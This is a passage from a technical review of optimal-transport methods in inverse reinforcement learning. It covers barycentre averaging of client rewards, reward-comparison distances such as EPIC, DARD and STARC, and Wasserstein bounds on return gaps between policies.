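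This example also tests Millard and Baheri's claim, drawn from the theorem, that a single weak client can't dominate the result. The bound depends on the average error, which one large error can make large. Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Robust Wasserstein barycenter*, call sensitivity to outliers a fundamental limitation of the classical barycentre and propose a more robust version. Linearised barycentres average transport maps from a fixed reference distribution, and *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* (2026) proves that corrupting a single input can move them arbitrarily far, however small that input's positive weight.

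A finite grid limits how far either the barycentre or an ordinary average of normalised rewards can move, and normalising stops a client from dominating either one merely because its reward values are large.

The assumption about local errors also doesn't account for reward ambiguity. Even with unlimited data, a maximum-entropy learner can recover r* plus a shaping term, in which case εᵢ doesn't shrink as the data grow. Restricting the features or penalising large weights may select one reward, but that reward isn't guaranteed to be close to r*.

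Converting p̄ back into a reward raises a further problem. The theorem uses the formula Z*p̄ − σ, where the multiplier Z* depends on the unknown true reward. If the agent acts forever and the features can represent any reward, using the wrong multiplier is harmless because it only changes the scale. In the gridworld, however, the server fits the result to two distances and has no constant feature to absorb σ, so the wrong multiplier can change the balance between the two weights.

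Millard and Baheri's second theorem bounds the return an agent loses by following an estimated reward. The loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error in any entry of the estimate. The bound is correct and useful, but it holds for any estimate, including the ordinary average.

### A barycentre that prefers worthless actions

The barycentre can fail even when every client's reward explains the expert perfectly. Take one state with five actions at positions 0 to 4. The expert always takes action 2, and two clients infer different rewards:

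| | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Client 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary average | 0.225 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.225 |
| W_2 barycentre | 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0 |

Both rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, so we can treat them as distributions with σ = 0. On a line, as Peyré proves, the quantile function of the W_2 barycentre is the average of the inputs' quantile functions. The quantile function gives the position reached after counting off a share u of the mass from the left. For client 1, it is 0 for the first 45% of the mass and 2 for the rest. For client 2, it is 2 for the first 55% and 4 for the rest. Averaging the positions gives three ranges:

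- For the first 45%, the average of 0 and 2 is 1.
- For the next 10%, the average of 2 and 2 is 2.
- For the last 45%, the average of 2 and 4 is 3.

The barycentre therefore gives the highest reward to actions 1 and 3, which have zero reward for both clients. An agent that follows it gets the lowest possible return under both rewards.

The clients share a peak at action 2, but the optimal plan moves most of it. Leaving the peak in place would mean moving 0.45 of the mass from action 0 to action 4, for a squared-distance cost of 0.45 × 16 = 7.2. Moving 0.45 from action 0 to action 2 and another 0.45 from action 2 to action 4 lowers the cost to 3.6, because with squared distances two short moves add up to less than one long one.

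The ordinary average can't fail in this way, because the set of rewards that explain an expert is convex. The same argument applies to the reward centroid of Lazzati and Metelli. A barycentre lies on a different path between rewards, and that path can leave the set.

Adding a larger σ doesn't reliably solve the problem. For any σ, a distribution that corresponds to the reward (0, 0.45, 0.10, 0.45, 0) remains a barycentre on the grid. Once σ reaches 0.225, the ordinary average is also a barycentre, so which action looks best depends on which barycentre the solver returns. Simple features may help more, because a reward made from two distances can't represent two arbitrary peaks and the least-squares step would smooth them out.

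Convexity guarantees less when clients face different environments. Each client's reward explains its own expert under its own transition rule, and the average may not explain any of the experts. For example, a client whose corridor is open could learn the shaped version of reward A, which misleads an agent in a corridor where the door to cell 3 is locked.

### When moving reward makes sense

Averaging by transport makes more sense when clients agree that there is one goal but disagree about where it is. Suppose two robots estimate the position of the same charging station, and one puts it in cell 1 and the other in cell 3. If their errors are independent and equally large, cell 2 is a good guess. The barycentre puts all the reward there, while the ordinary average puts none there. But if there are two stations, the ordinary average is right and the barycentre sends both robots to an empty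 cell.

Epidemiologists face the same choice when they combine forecasts. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, compare averaging probabilities with averaging quantiles, which gives the W_2 barycentre for forecasts of a single number. In their example, one forecast is centred on 100 cases and another on 120. Averaging quantiles gives a single peak at 110, while averaging probabilities keeps two peaks. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, explain that averaging quantiles treats the forecasts as uncertain estimates of one true distribution, while averaging probabilities treats them as alternatives, any of which might be true.

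Statisticians distinguish amplitude variation (differences in height) from phase variation (differences in location or timing). *Amplitude-Phase Analysis of the COVID-19 Point Process and the Early Countermeasures* (2026) describes these as fluctuations along the y-axis and the x-axis, respectively. Transport suits phase variation. In simulations with distorted copies of a two-peaked pattern, *Amplitude and phase variation of point processes* (2016) found that the smoothed Wasserstein mean recovered the peaks with little apparent bias, unlike the arithmetic mean.

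Millard and Baheri's gridworld doesn't really test this case. The distance to the goal is one of the features, so every client is already given the goal's position. Their rewards differ in how much the goal and the obstacles matter, which is closer to amplitude variation. A better test would give clients noisy information about the goal's position and compare the barycentre with an ordinary average of the same normalised rewards.

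The later paper *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (Millard, Alm and colleagues, 2026) applies barycentres to objects that are already distributions. Its clients learn the distribution of returns instead of inferring a reward. The server averages the clients' model parameters, which can blur separate peaks and hide rare disasters. Each client therefore computes a barycentre of its own recent return distributions, giving more weight to those with worse outcomes, and keeps the merged model close to it. In the paper's experiments, this reduced accidents and other catastrophes compared with methods that focus on average returns. Returns are numbers on a line, so the method needs neither a shift nor an invented distance between actions.

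Another option is to fit one shared reward to all the clients' demonstrations instead of merging finished rewards. *Recovering Reward Functions from Distributed Expert Demonstrations via Bi-level Maximum-likelihood Optimization* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does this without collecting the demonstrations in one place. The clients update the reward and their estimates of Q locally, and the server averages both after every few steps. In simulated robot control, the method recovered better rewards than all the centralised baselines in 12 of 20 tasks.

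Jiang's group assume that all clients share the same transition rule, so their data don't determine the usual shaping terms. Cao and colleagues' result on experts in different environments suggests that fitting a reward jointly across such environments could narrow these terms down. Fitting rewards separately and then averaging them loses much of that advantage, whichever average the server uses.

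## How do transport distances compare with distances designed for rewards?

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by training an agent on it and scoring the agent with the true reward. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method and explain that it can make a good reward look bad if training fails, or a bad reward look good if the test environment never exposes the mistake. The second problem can occur, for example, when the reward is wrong only about how the options below the best one compare.

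Researchers have therefore designed distances that compare rewards directly. Unlike the transport distances described so far, these first remove any differences that don't affect behaviour. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes them as particularly suitable when the true reward is available, because they don't require training a policy.

### EPIC

Gleave's group proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It begins by replacing each reward with a version that contains no potential shaping:

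C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are independent draws from a chosen distribution over states, and A is a draw from a chosen distribution over actions. If we add the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R, the average of γR(s′, A, S′) changes by γ²E[Φ(S′)] − γΦ(s′), which cancels the γΦ(s′). The average of −R(s, A, S′) changes by Φ(s) − γE[Φ(S′)], which cancels the −Φ(s). The last term cancels the remaining expectations, because S and S′ have the same distribution.

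The next step is to sample transitions from a coverage distribution and calculate the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The EPIC distance is

D_EPIC = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 when the canonical rewards are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are perfectly anticorrelated. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the EPIC distance either.

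With one state and three equally weighted actions, canonical shaping just subtracts the average reward. The EPIC distance is 0 between (0, 1, 2) and (10, 11, 12), and 1 between (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10). Treating the rewards as mass gave transport distances of 0.61 and 0.12 for the same pairs, which wrongly puts the rewards that differ only by a constant farther apart than the rewards that rank the actions in opposite orders. The EPIC distance between (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9), which agree only about the best action, is 0.82.

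EPIC also limits regret. If an agent follows the optimal policy for R_B instead of the one for R_A, its loss under R_A is at most

16K‖R_A‖₂ D_EPIC / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖₂ is the root mean square of the reward over the coverage distribution. K measures how badly that distribution can underrepresent what the agents do. At every time step, the probability that either optimal policy makes a given transition must be at most K times the transition's probability under the coverage distribution.

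The corridor has 27 combinations of state, action and next state. If the coverage distribution weights them equally, the expert's first move has probability 1 under its policy but 1/27 under the coverage distribution, so K is 27. For reward A, ‖R_A‖₂ is about 0.58, which makes the bound about 499 times the EPIC distance. No agent can lose more than 1/2 under reward A, so the bound is informative only when the EPIC distance is below about 0.001.

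EPIC was more useful in practice than this bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues tested it in a simulated maze where a point has to get around a wall to a goal. They used several methods to learn rewards from data generated with the true reward, then trained new agents on each learned reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward, computed on transitions from a random agent, an expert, or a mixture of the two. AIRL is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and a policy together.

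| Reward | Distance: random | Distance: expert | Distance: mixture | Return: original maze | Return: new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences between paths | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
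| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Agents trained on the true reward scored −5.2 and −6.6. Small distances predicted good returns for the four learned rewards, even in the new maze. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze (−5.4 and −5.1), but new agents trained on the same rewards failed, which evaluating only AIRL's own policies would have missed.

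Gleave's group designed the Mirage reward to make the test fail. It matches the true reward except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random agents seldom reach that spot and experts almost never do, so the distance was tiny under either distribution. It was large only under the mixture of the two, where agents get around the wall but also stray from the best path.

EPIC is also fast to compute. On a simpler task, a quick version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies for the same rewards would have taken about four hours.

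### Transport in the EPIC bound

K can be infinite in a continuous space, because an optimal policy may follow a single path that has probability zero under the coverage distribution. Changing the reward along that path would change the regret but not the EPIC distance. Gleave and colleagues therefore assume that rewards have slope at most L, so that two rewards that nearly agree on average can't differ sharply at one point.

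They then replace K with a relaxed Wasserstein distance, W_α(μ, ν). All the mass of μ still has to move onto ν at the lowest total cost, but each point y may receive up to αν(y) instead of exactly ν(y). When α is 1, this is the ordinary W_1, but the subscript α is not the order p in W_p.

For example, suppose the coverage distribution is uniform over ten cells in a row, one unit apart, and a policy is certain to be in the last cell. With α = 1, the policy's mass has to spread over all ten cells, so the transport distance is 4.5. With α = 2, it only has to spread over the nearest five, and the distance is 2. With α = 10, it can stay where it is, so the distance is 0.

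The regret bound becomes

16‖R_A‖₂ ( αD_EPIC/(1 − γ) + L Σₜ γᵗBₜ )

where Bₜ is the W_α distance from the transitions made at time t to the coverage distribution, for whichever of the two optimal policies is further away. A larger α reduces the transport cost but multiplies the EPIC distance. Once α reaches K, the transport term is zero and the finite bound returns.

In the theorem as printed, L is the slope of the original rewards, but the proof requires the slope of the rewards after canonical shaping and normalisation. If L were the original slope, dividing both rewards by 1,000 would make the transport term 1,000 times smaller relative to the regret, even though it would change neither the optimal policies nor the EPIC distance.

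The transport term in this bound measures how well the comparison data cover the transitions an agent will make after deployment, while D_EPIC measures how far apart the rewards are. The transport term can therefore be large for identical rewards and zero for opposite ones. Pareto inverse reinforcement learning, a 2024 method for learning policies that balance several objectives in different ways, uses this bound.

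### Transitions that can't happen

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it evaluates rewards on transitions that may be impossible, such as a robot teleporting across a room. This makes sense if the environment might change, but a learned reward was never trained on such transitions, so its values there are arbitrary.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, demonstrated the problem using a reward that was equivalent to the true one on possible transitions but random noise on impossible ones. In a simulated task where an agent has to avoid bouncing balls, the EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.64, although agents trained on the partly random reward did well.

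Their alternative is the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD. It draws S′ from the states the agent can reach from s, and a further state S″ from those it can reach from s′:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

DARD gives the noisy reward a distance of 0. It also did better than EPIC on learned rewards in Reacher, a task with a simulated robot arm. Agents there scored 82.3 when trained on a reward learned by regression and 32.8 when trained on one learned from preferences. With transitions from a random agent, EPIC wrongly gave the preference reward a smaller distance from the true reward (0.165) than the regression reward (0.182). DARD ordered them correctly, with 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the regression reward, but the gap was small for such a large difference in performance.

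Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, because noise then dominates the comparison. They don't prove a regret bound for it. The last term in DARD's formula can still involve impossible transitions, since S″ is reachable from s′ but not necessarily from S′.

Skalse and colleagues use this gap to construct a counterexample. Three states form a loop, and both actions move the agent to the next state. Two reward functions are zero on every possible transition, but on impossible transitions one gives 1 for the first action and the other gives 1 for the second. Every policy has a return of 0 under both, yet the DARD distance between the two reward functions is positive.

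Missing transitions cause a related problem. In a 10 × 10 gridworld, an agent that can only step to neighbouring cells can make fewer than 400 of the 10,000 or more transitions that EPIC averages over. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, measured the effect with eight states and rewards that differed only by shaping. EPIC should give all of these rewards the same canonical value, and it did with complete data. But the values had a standard deviation of 2.84 when about a third of the transitions were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

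Nyanhongo's group proposes a distance called SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), which adds four more averages to the canonical formula. These cancel the remaining shaping while relying mostly on transitions that follow the environment's dynamics. SRRD has an upper bound on regret. When the group used inverse reinforcement learning to infer rewards from different agents, SRRD grouped rewards from the same agent together better than EPIC or DARD. Like DARD, SRRD takes more computation than EPIC for the same sample sizes.

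### STARC

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, also removes changes to rewards on impossible transitions. It does this by removing redistribution over next states as well as potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues define a whole family of distances, each with three steps:

1. Canonicalise: apply a linear map c that sends two rewards to the same result exactly when they differ only by shaping and redistribution.
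2. Normalise: divide c(R) by its size under some norm n, which removes the scale. If c(R) is zero, leave it alone.
3. Measure: apply a metric m that agrees with some norm up to constant factors.

One choice of c is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL. Pick any fixed policy π, and let V be its value function under R. Then

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is the state that follows action a. This is the gain from taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. Shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so it cancels, and averaging over S′ removes redistribution.

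If π is the expert's policy, c(R) is −G, where G(s, a) is the loss from a single mistake. We can therefore compare rewards A and B using the losses already calculated for the corridor. The agent has three actions in every cell, and pushing left against the wall in cell 1 costs the same as staying there. The losses add up to 2.25 under A and 3.75 under B. Dividing by these totals gives:

| Mistake | Share of losses under A | Share of losses under B |
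|---|---|---|
| Pushing left in cell 1 | 1/9 | 1/5 |
| Staying in cell 1 | 1/9 | 1/5 |
| Moving left from cell 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Staying in cell 2 | 2/9 | 2/15 |
| Moving left from cell 3 | 2/9 | 2/15 |

The absolute differences add up to 16/45, or about 0.36, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. The distance is positive because A and B rank some policies differently. The distance between reward A and its shaped version is 0.

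Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance gives an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. Regret here means the return lost under R₁ by switching to a policy that doesn't lower the return under R₂, divided by the range of possible returns under R₁.

For the upper bound, if two rewards differ by at most e in every entry, then each policy's returns under them differ by at most e/(1 − γ). Switching policies without lowering the return under one reward therefore lowers the return under the other by at most 2e/(1 − γ). The proof applies this to the standardised rewards. Undoing the normalisation multiplies the loss by n(c(R₁)), which is at most a constant times the range of possible returns.

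The proof of the lower bound uses a small ball inside the polytope of footprints, with the same dimension as the polytope. One diameter of this ball follows the direction in which R₁ changes fastest while R₂ stays constant. The policies at its two ends have the same return under R₂, but their returns under R₁ differ in proportion to the sine of the angle between the projections of R₁ and R₂ onto the directions in which footprints can vary. That angle is at least a constant times the STARC distance.

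In the corridor, stopping in cell 2 has a return of 1 under B, and so does a mixture of the expert's policy (weight 2/3) and the idle policy (weight 1/3). Under A, stopping in cell 2 has a return of 0 and the mixture has a return of 1/3. Switching from the mixture to stopping in cell 2 therefore lowers the return under A by two thirds of A's range, which is the worst case. The constant in the upper bound has to be at least 0.67/0.36 ≈ 1.9.

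Any distance that gives both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret must equal STARC up to constant factors. If w is the worst-case regret, and distances d₁ and d₂ satisfy L₁d₁ ≤ w ≤ U₁d₁ and L₂d₂ ≤ w ≤ U₂d₂, then L₁d₁ ≤ U₂d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Likewise, d₂ is at most U₁/L₂ times d₁.

EPIC has neither bound in this sense. If we take reward A and its negative and add 1,000 to both for the impossible jump from cell 1 to cell 3, the two rewards become almost perfectly correlated. The EPIC distance is then close to 0, but the best policy under one reward is the worst under the other. Gleave's bound still holds because ‖R_A‖₂ is now huge, but it is too loose to be useful for a corridor where the agent can only gain or lose 1/2.

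The lower bound fails when only one action in one state is rewarded. Suppose one reward function gives 1 if the agent stays in that state after taking the action and 0.1 if it moves to another, while a second reward function swaps these values. Under either function, a policy that takes the action more often is better, whatever the transition probabilities. The EPIC distance between the two functions is still positive.

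Gleave's group accepted the lack of a lower bound on regret because, as they point out, no reward distance can provide one in every environment. For example, if the next state is random regardless of the agent's action, all policies are equally good for any reward that depends only on the state. STARC avoids this objection by using the environment's transition probabilities. In this example, VAL maps every such reward to zero.

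VAL needs the value function of a fixed policy, which in a large environment means training a neural network. Skalse and colleagues point out that VAL only needs samples of transitions, not their probabilities, and that the fixed policy can be as simple as acting at random. Nyanhongo and colleagues later objected that direct comparison was supposed to avoid this kind of iterative computation. Evaluating one fixed policy is usually easier than finding the best one, but it still takes much more computation than EPIC's averages.

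A STARC distance also has to be recalculated whenever the transition probabilities change. When nobody knows how the environment will change, EPIC's use of impossible transitions is an advantage, provided the rewards on those transitions are meaningful.

### How well the distances predict regret

To compare these distances, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They tried 223 combinations of canonicalisation, normalisation and metric on 49,152 pairs of rewards, and measured how strongly each combination correlated with regret. Regret here was the loss under one reward from following the optimal policy for the other, averaged over both directions. Below, L1 is the sum of absolute differences, and L2 is the square root of the sum of squared differences.

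| Canonicalisation | Normalised and measured with L2 | Normalised and measured with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 |

VAL was better than EPIC's canonical shaping in 40 of 42 combinations, but part of EPIC's disadvantage comes from counting impossible transitions at full weight. Weighting each transition by its probability and using L1 raised the correlation to 0.830 for EPIC and 0.835 for DARD. The best combination, at 0.876, also used a weighted norm, and it removed shaping but not redistribution. Normalisation mattered even more than canonicalisation. Without normalisation, VAL's correlations were between 0.14 and 0.17.

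The reward pairs were not independent. They came from 192 environments with 16 starting pairs each, and the researchers compared one reward in each starting pair with 16 points on the path to the other. Distance and regret both tend to grow along such a path, which probably raises all the correlations, so the ranking of methods is more informative than the exact values.

Skalse's group also estimated STARC distances in Reacher, where the states are continuous and the proofs don't apply. On a scale from 0 to 2, the true reward was 0.90 from a shaped version of itself, 1.26 from a version with a second, less important target, 1.38 from a random reward and 1.71 from its own negative. The order is right, but the first distance should be 0. The group attributes the error to sampling noise, which always adds to a sum of absolute differences. The estimates can therefore be used to rank rewards,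 but not to decide whether a learned reward is close enough to the true one.

### Using transport inside STARC

A transport distance between raw normalised rewards can't have either bound. The lower bound fails because the distance can be positive for two rewards that rank all policies alike. Adding an ever larger constant to two opposite rewards breaks the upper bound, since the distance approaches zero while the regret stays at 100% of the range.

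Both problems disappear if we canonicalise first. The canonical reward has negative entries, so W_1 doesn't apply to it directly, but the dual form of W_1 extends easily. For a list v of positive and negative numbers on the state-action pairs, the bounded-Lipschitz norm is

‖v‖_BL = max over f of Σₓ f(x)v(x), where |f(x)| ≤ 1 and f has slope at most one

The limit |f(x)| ≤ 1 allows for leftover mass. Instead of moving a unit of mass, we can create or destroy it at a cost of 1. If VAL uses the policy that chooses all actions equally often, the canonical reward sums to zero in every state, so we can drop the limit and move the positive part of v onto its negative part with ordinary transport.

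On a finite set, the bounded-Lipschitz norm agrees with L1 up to constants. Let δ be the smallest distance between two different state-action pairs. Since |f| is at most 1, ‖v‖_BL can't exceed ‖v‖₁. If δ is at most 2, we can also choose f to be δ/2 where v is positive and −δ/2 where it is negative, which respects the slope limit. So

(δ/2)‖v‖₁ ≤ ‖v‖_BL ≤ ‖v‖₁

Skalse and colleagues allow any norm in the measuring step, so this one gives a STARC distance with both regret bounds.

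Transport distances add sensitivity to where two rewards differ. Suppose one state has eleven actions, numbered 0 to 10 and spaced 0.1 apart. The true reward is 1 for action 5 and 0 for the rest, while a learned reward places the 1 on action 6 or action 9 instead. We subtract the average from each reward, normalise with L1, and measure the difference with either L1 or the bounded-Lipschitz norm. The last three columns repeat the calculation for an agent whose imprecise motor performs the chosen action half the time and each neighbouring action a quarter of the time.

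| Learned reward pays for | Loss | L1 | Transport | Loss, imprecise motor | L1, imprecise motor | Transport, imprecise motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 6 | 100% | 1.10 | 0.055 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.069 |
| Action 9 | 100% | 1.10 | 0.220 | 100% | 1.38 | 0.275 |

With a precise motor, both learned rewards are equally bad, and the L1 distance correctly scores them the same. Transport makes the near miss look four times better than the far one, although the agent gets none of the reward in either case. With an imprecise motor, the near miss is better, but the L1 distance already reflects this without transport, because canonicalising replaces each action's reward with the average reward for what the agent actually does when it chooses that action.

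Transport is therefore most useful when nearness matters for a reason that the transition probabilities don't capture. For example, a designer may expect the deployed robot to have a less precise motor than the simulated one. The designer can encode that expectation in the ground metric, but has to choose the metric, and the regret bounds don't show whether the choice is right.

Transport also cannot improve the bounds by more than a constant factor, because every distance with both bounds is already within a constant factor of STARC. It can make the constants worse. In the example, δ is 0.1, so the constant in the upper bound may need to be up to 20 times larger than for L1, and that factor grows without limit as the grid gets finer.

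Constant factors can still matter in practice. With VAL and some form of normalisation, the correlation with regret ranged from 0.707 to 0.873 when only the norms changed. None of the 223 combinations used a transport norm. Gridworlds or robot tasks would be a better test of one than random environments, whose states have no natural distances between them.

A different guarantee does hold on a fine grid. If a policy's footprint and its slope are both at most M, then the footprint divided by M is one of the functions f in the definition of the norm. The policy's returns under two rewards therefore differ by at most M/(1 − γ) times the bounded-Lipschitz distance between those rewards. M can be small for an agent that spreads its time smoothly over similar actions, but an optimal policy often puts all its weight on one action in each state, which makes its footprint steep and M large.

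## What does the distance between two policies' behaviour say about reward?

Bounding returns by the Lipschitz constant of a policy's occupancy measure works poorly, because that constant is often large for optimal policies. Bounding them by the Lipschitz constant of the reward works better, and the transport distance then compares two occupancy measures instead of two rewards.

### The return bound

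In its dual form, W_1 between two footprints is

W_1(ρ₁, ρ₂) = max over f with slope at most one of [ ⟨f, ρ₁⟩ − ⟨f, ρ₂⟩ ]

We can read each f as a reward. Then ⟨f, ρ⟩ is the average reward a policy collects, weighted by discounted time, and W_1 is the largest gap in average reward that any reward with slope at most one could produce between the two policies. If the true reward R has slope L, then R/L has slope one, so its gap can't exceed W_1. Multiplying by L and dividing by 1 − γ gives

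|J(π₁) − J(π₂)| ≤ L · W_1(ρ₁, ρ₂) / (1 − γ)

The bound holds for every reward with slope at most L, so we don't need to know which one is the true reward. *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?* (Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues, 2024) gives this derivation and credits the bound to a 2015 paper by Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta.

Fan and Ramadge (2020) prove a similar bound in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They use total variation, which measures how much mass has to move but not how far. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the gap in return is at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the total variation. The table applies both bounds to the expert and the idle agent in the corridor, with a ground metric that counts only cells. W_1 is 3/4, half of the mass has to move, and rewards A and B both have slope 1.

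| | Reward A (0, 0, 1) | Reward B (0, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual gap in return | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Bound from W_1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bound from total variation | 1 | 2 |

The W_1 bound is exact for B, because B is the Kantorovich potential for these two policies. For A, total variation does better.

Fan and Ramadge study agents that plan with a learned model of the environment, and they use W_1 when transitions are deterministic. In that case, the total variation between the predicted and true next states is 1 whether the predicted position is slightly or wildly wrong. The bound also needs a smooth reward, which is common in simulated robotics. Their example is forward velocity minus the squared size of the action, which has a bounded slope as long as the actions are bounded.

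The value function can be steep even when the reward is smooth. Fan and Ramadge describe a robot that falls after a small push to its leg and then collects bad rewards for a long time. The return bound can handle this case because a fallen robot visits different states from a walking one, so the two footprints are far apart even if the policies differ only slightly.

This advantage disappears if we compare only the actions that two policies take in the same states. In *Global Convergence of Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Gao and Li (2026) calculate how the return changes when every action moves a little. Without the entropy bonus, the rate of change depends on the slope of Q with respect to the action. Q includes the consequences of a fall, so it can be steep even where the reward isn't.

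### Taking the shaping out of the slope

Potential shaping can make a reward arbitrarily steep, but it cancels when we subtract one policy's return from another's. We can therefore replace L with the smallest slope that any shaped version of the reward has:

L* = min over Φ of the slope of R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The shaped reward can depend on the action, so the ground metric has to include actions too. In the corridor, we can place left, stay and right at −1, 0 and 1 and add the distance between actions to the distance between cells. This raises W_1 between the expert and the idle agent to 3/2. Reward A still has slope 1, so the original bound is 3.

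If Φ is the optimal value function under A, the shaped reward is −G, where G is the loss from a single mistake. This reward is 0 for the best actions and between −1/4 and −3/4 for mistakes, and its slope is only 1/2. The bound falls to 1.5, while the actual gap is 0.5.

The improvement can be much larger. With Φ = 0, 0, 400, the shaped version of A has slope 399, and the original bound is 1,197. The sharpened bound is still at most 1.5, because L* is the same for A and all its shaped versions.

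If every state is reachable, L* is the smallest constant that, multiplied by W_1, bounds the gap in average reward for every pair of policies. By duality, L* is the maximum of ⟨R, ν⟩ over all vectors ν that have transport cost at most 1 and are orthogonal to every shaping term. Take a ν that attains this maximum and an occupancy measure that is positive on every state-action pair. Adding a small enough positive multiple of ν to this measure gives another occupancy measure, and the policies corresponding to the two measures have a gap in average reward of exactly L* times W_1.

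The cancellation requires both policies to face the same transition rule, discount factor and starting distribution.

### A cliff at the end of the line

This example uses a line of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, with the same three actions and ground metric and a discount factor of 0.9. Cell 10 is a cliff, where the agent receives −100 at every step, and the reward is 0 everywhere else.

Two agents start in cell 4. One stays there, while the other steps right and stays in cell 5. The second agent spends 0.1 of its discounted time on the step and 0.9 in cell 5. Stepping right and staying in cell 5 are each a distance of 1 from staying in cell 4, so W_1 is 1. Both agents have a return of 0.

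Now suppose both agents start in cell 9 and behave as before. W_1 is again 1, but the second agent goes over the cliff and loses 900.

The bound holds in both cases only because the slope is so large. The reward drops by 100 between neighbouring cells, so L is 100 and the bound is 1,000. With an assumed slope of 1, the bound would have been 10. Shaping can't lower the bound much. With the optimal value function as Φ, the slope is 90 and the bound is 900. The agent at the cliff loses exactly 900, so L* can't be smaller than 90.

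A small W_1 therefore rules out a large loss only if the reward changes gradually. The true reward in inverse reinforcement learning is unknown, so a limit on its slope has to come from other knowledge of the task. We can't tell from watching the expert avoid cell 10 whether the penalty there is 1 or 100. Gleave and colleagues limited the slope in their regret bound for a similar reason.

Two policies can be far apart in W_1 and still be equally good under the true reward. A large W_1 guarantees only that some reward with slope at most one gives them very different values. Abdullah, Pacchiano and Draief (2018) use this in *Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Distance Regularisation, with Applications to Multipolicy Learning*. A telecommunications network needs backup policies that perform well but don't depend on the same links, so their method can reward an agent for being far from an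 existing policy. Reversing the sign of this term draws the agent towards a known good route.

Abdullah's group compare distributions over whole paths instead of occupancy measures, so two policies count as close if they follow similar paths.

### What the Kantorovich potential reveals about the reward

Among rewards with slope at most one, the function f that attains W_1 is the one under which the expert outperforms the learner by the most. But f need not be the expert's own reward, because it depends only on the two footprints and the ground metric. The corridor expert produces the same footprint under A and B, so f is the same whichever is the true reward.

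The potential also becomes less informative as the learner improves. In the next table, distance again depends only on the cells, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the values of f in the three cells.

| Learner's behaviour | W_1 from the expert | Functions that attain it |
|---|---|---|
| Never leaves cell 1 | 3/4 | 0, 1, 2, plus any constant |
| Stops in cell 2 | 1/4 | f₃ = f₂ + 1, with f₁ anywhere from f₂ − 1 to f₂ + 1 |
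| Copies the expert | 0 | Every function with slope at most one |

When the learner stops in cell 2, the function with values 1, 0, 1 is a valid potential. A new agent trained on it would never leave cell 1, because staying there earns a return of 2, while following the expert earns only 1.5. A potential can therefore fail to explain the expert even when it correctly shows the current learner how to improve.

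When the learner copies the expert exactly, ⟨f, ρ_E⟩ − ⟨f, ρ⟩ is zero for every f, so every function with slope at most one attains the maximum. These functions include 0, 0, 0 and 2, 1, 0, and the second gives the agent the highest reward for staying in cell 1. ρ_E alone would have ruled out 2, 1, 0, because the expert isn't optimal under it. When the learner matches the expert, the potential therefore contains less information about the reward than the data used to compute it.

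### Wasserstein adversarial imitation learning

Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, turned the potential into a training signal. They start from a standard form of apprenticeship learning, in which a learner looks for the policy that minimises

−H(π) + max over r in 𝓡 of [ ⟨r, ρ_E⟩ − ⟨r, ρ_π⟩ ]

Here H is the policy's discounted entropy, a measure of its randomness, and 𝓡 is the set of rewards the learner considers. The second term is a total-variation distance if 𝓡 contains all rewards between −1 and 1, and W_1 if it contains all rewards with slope at most one.

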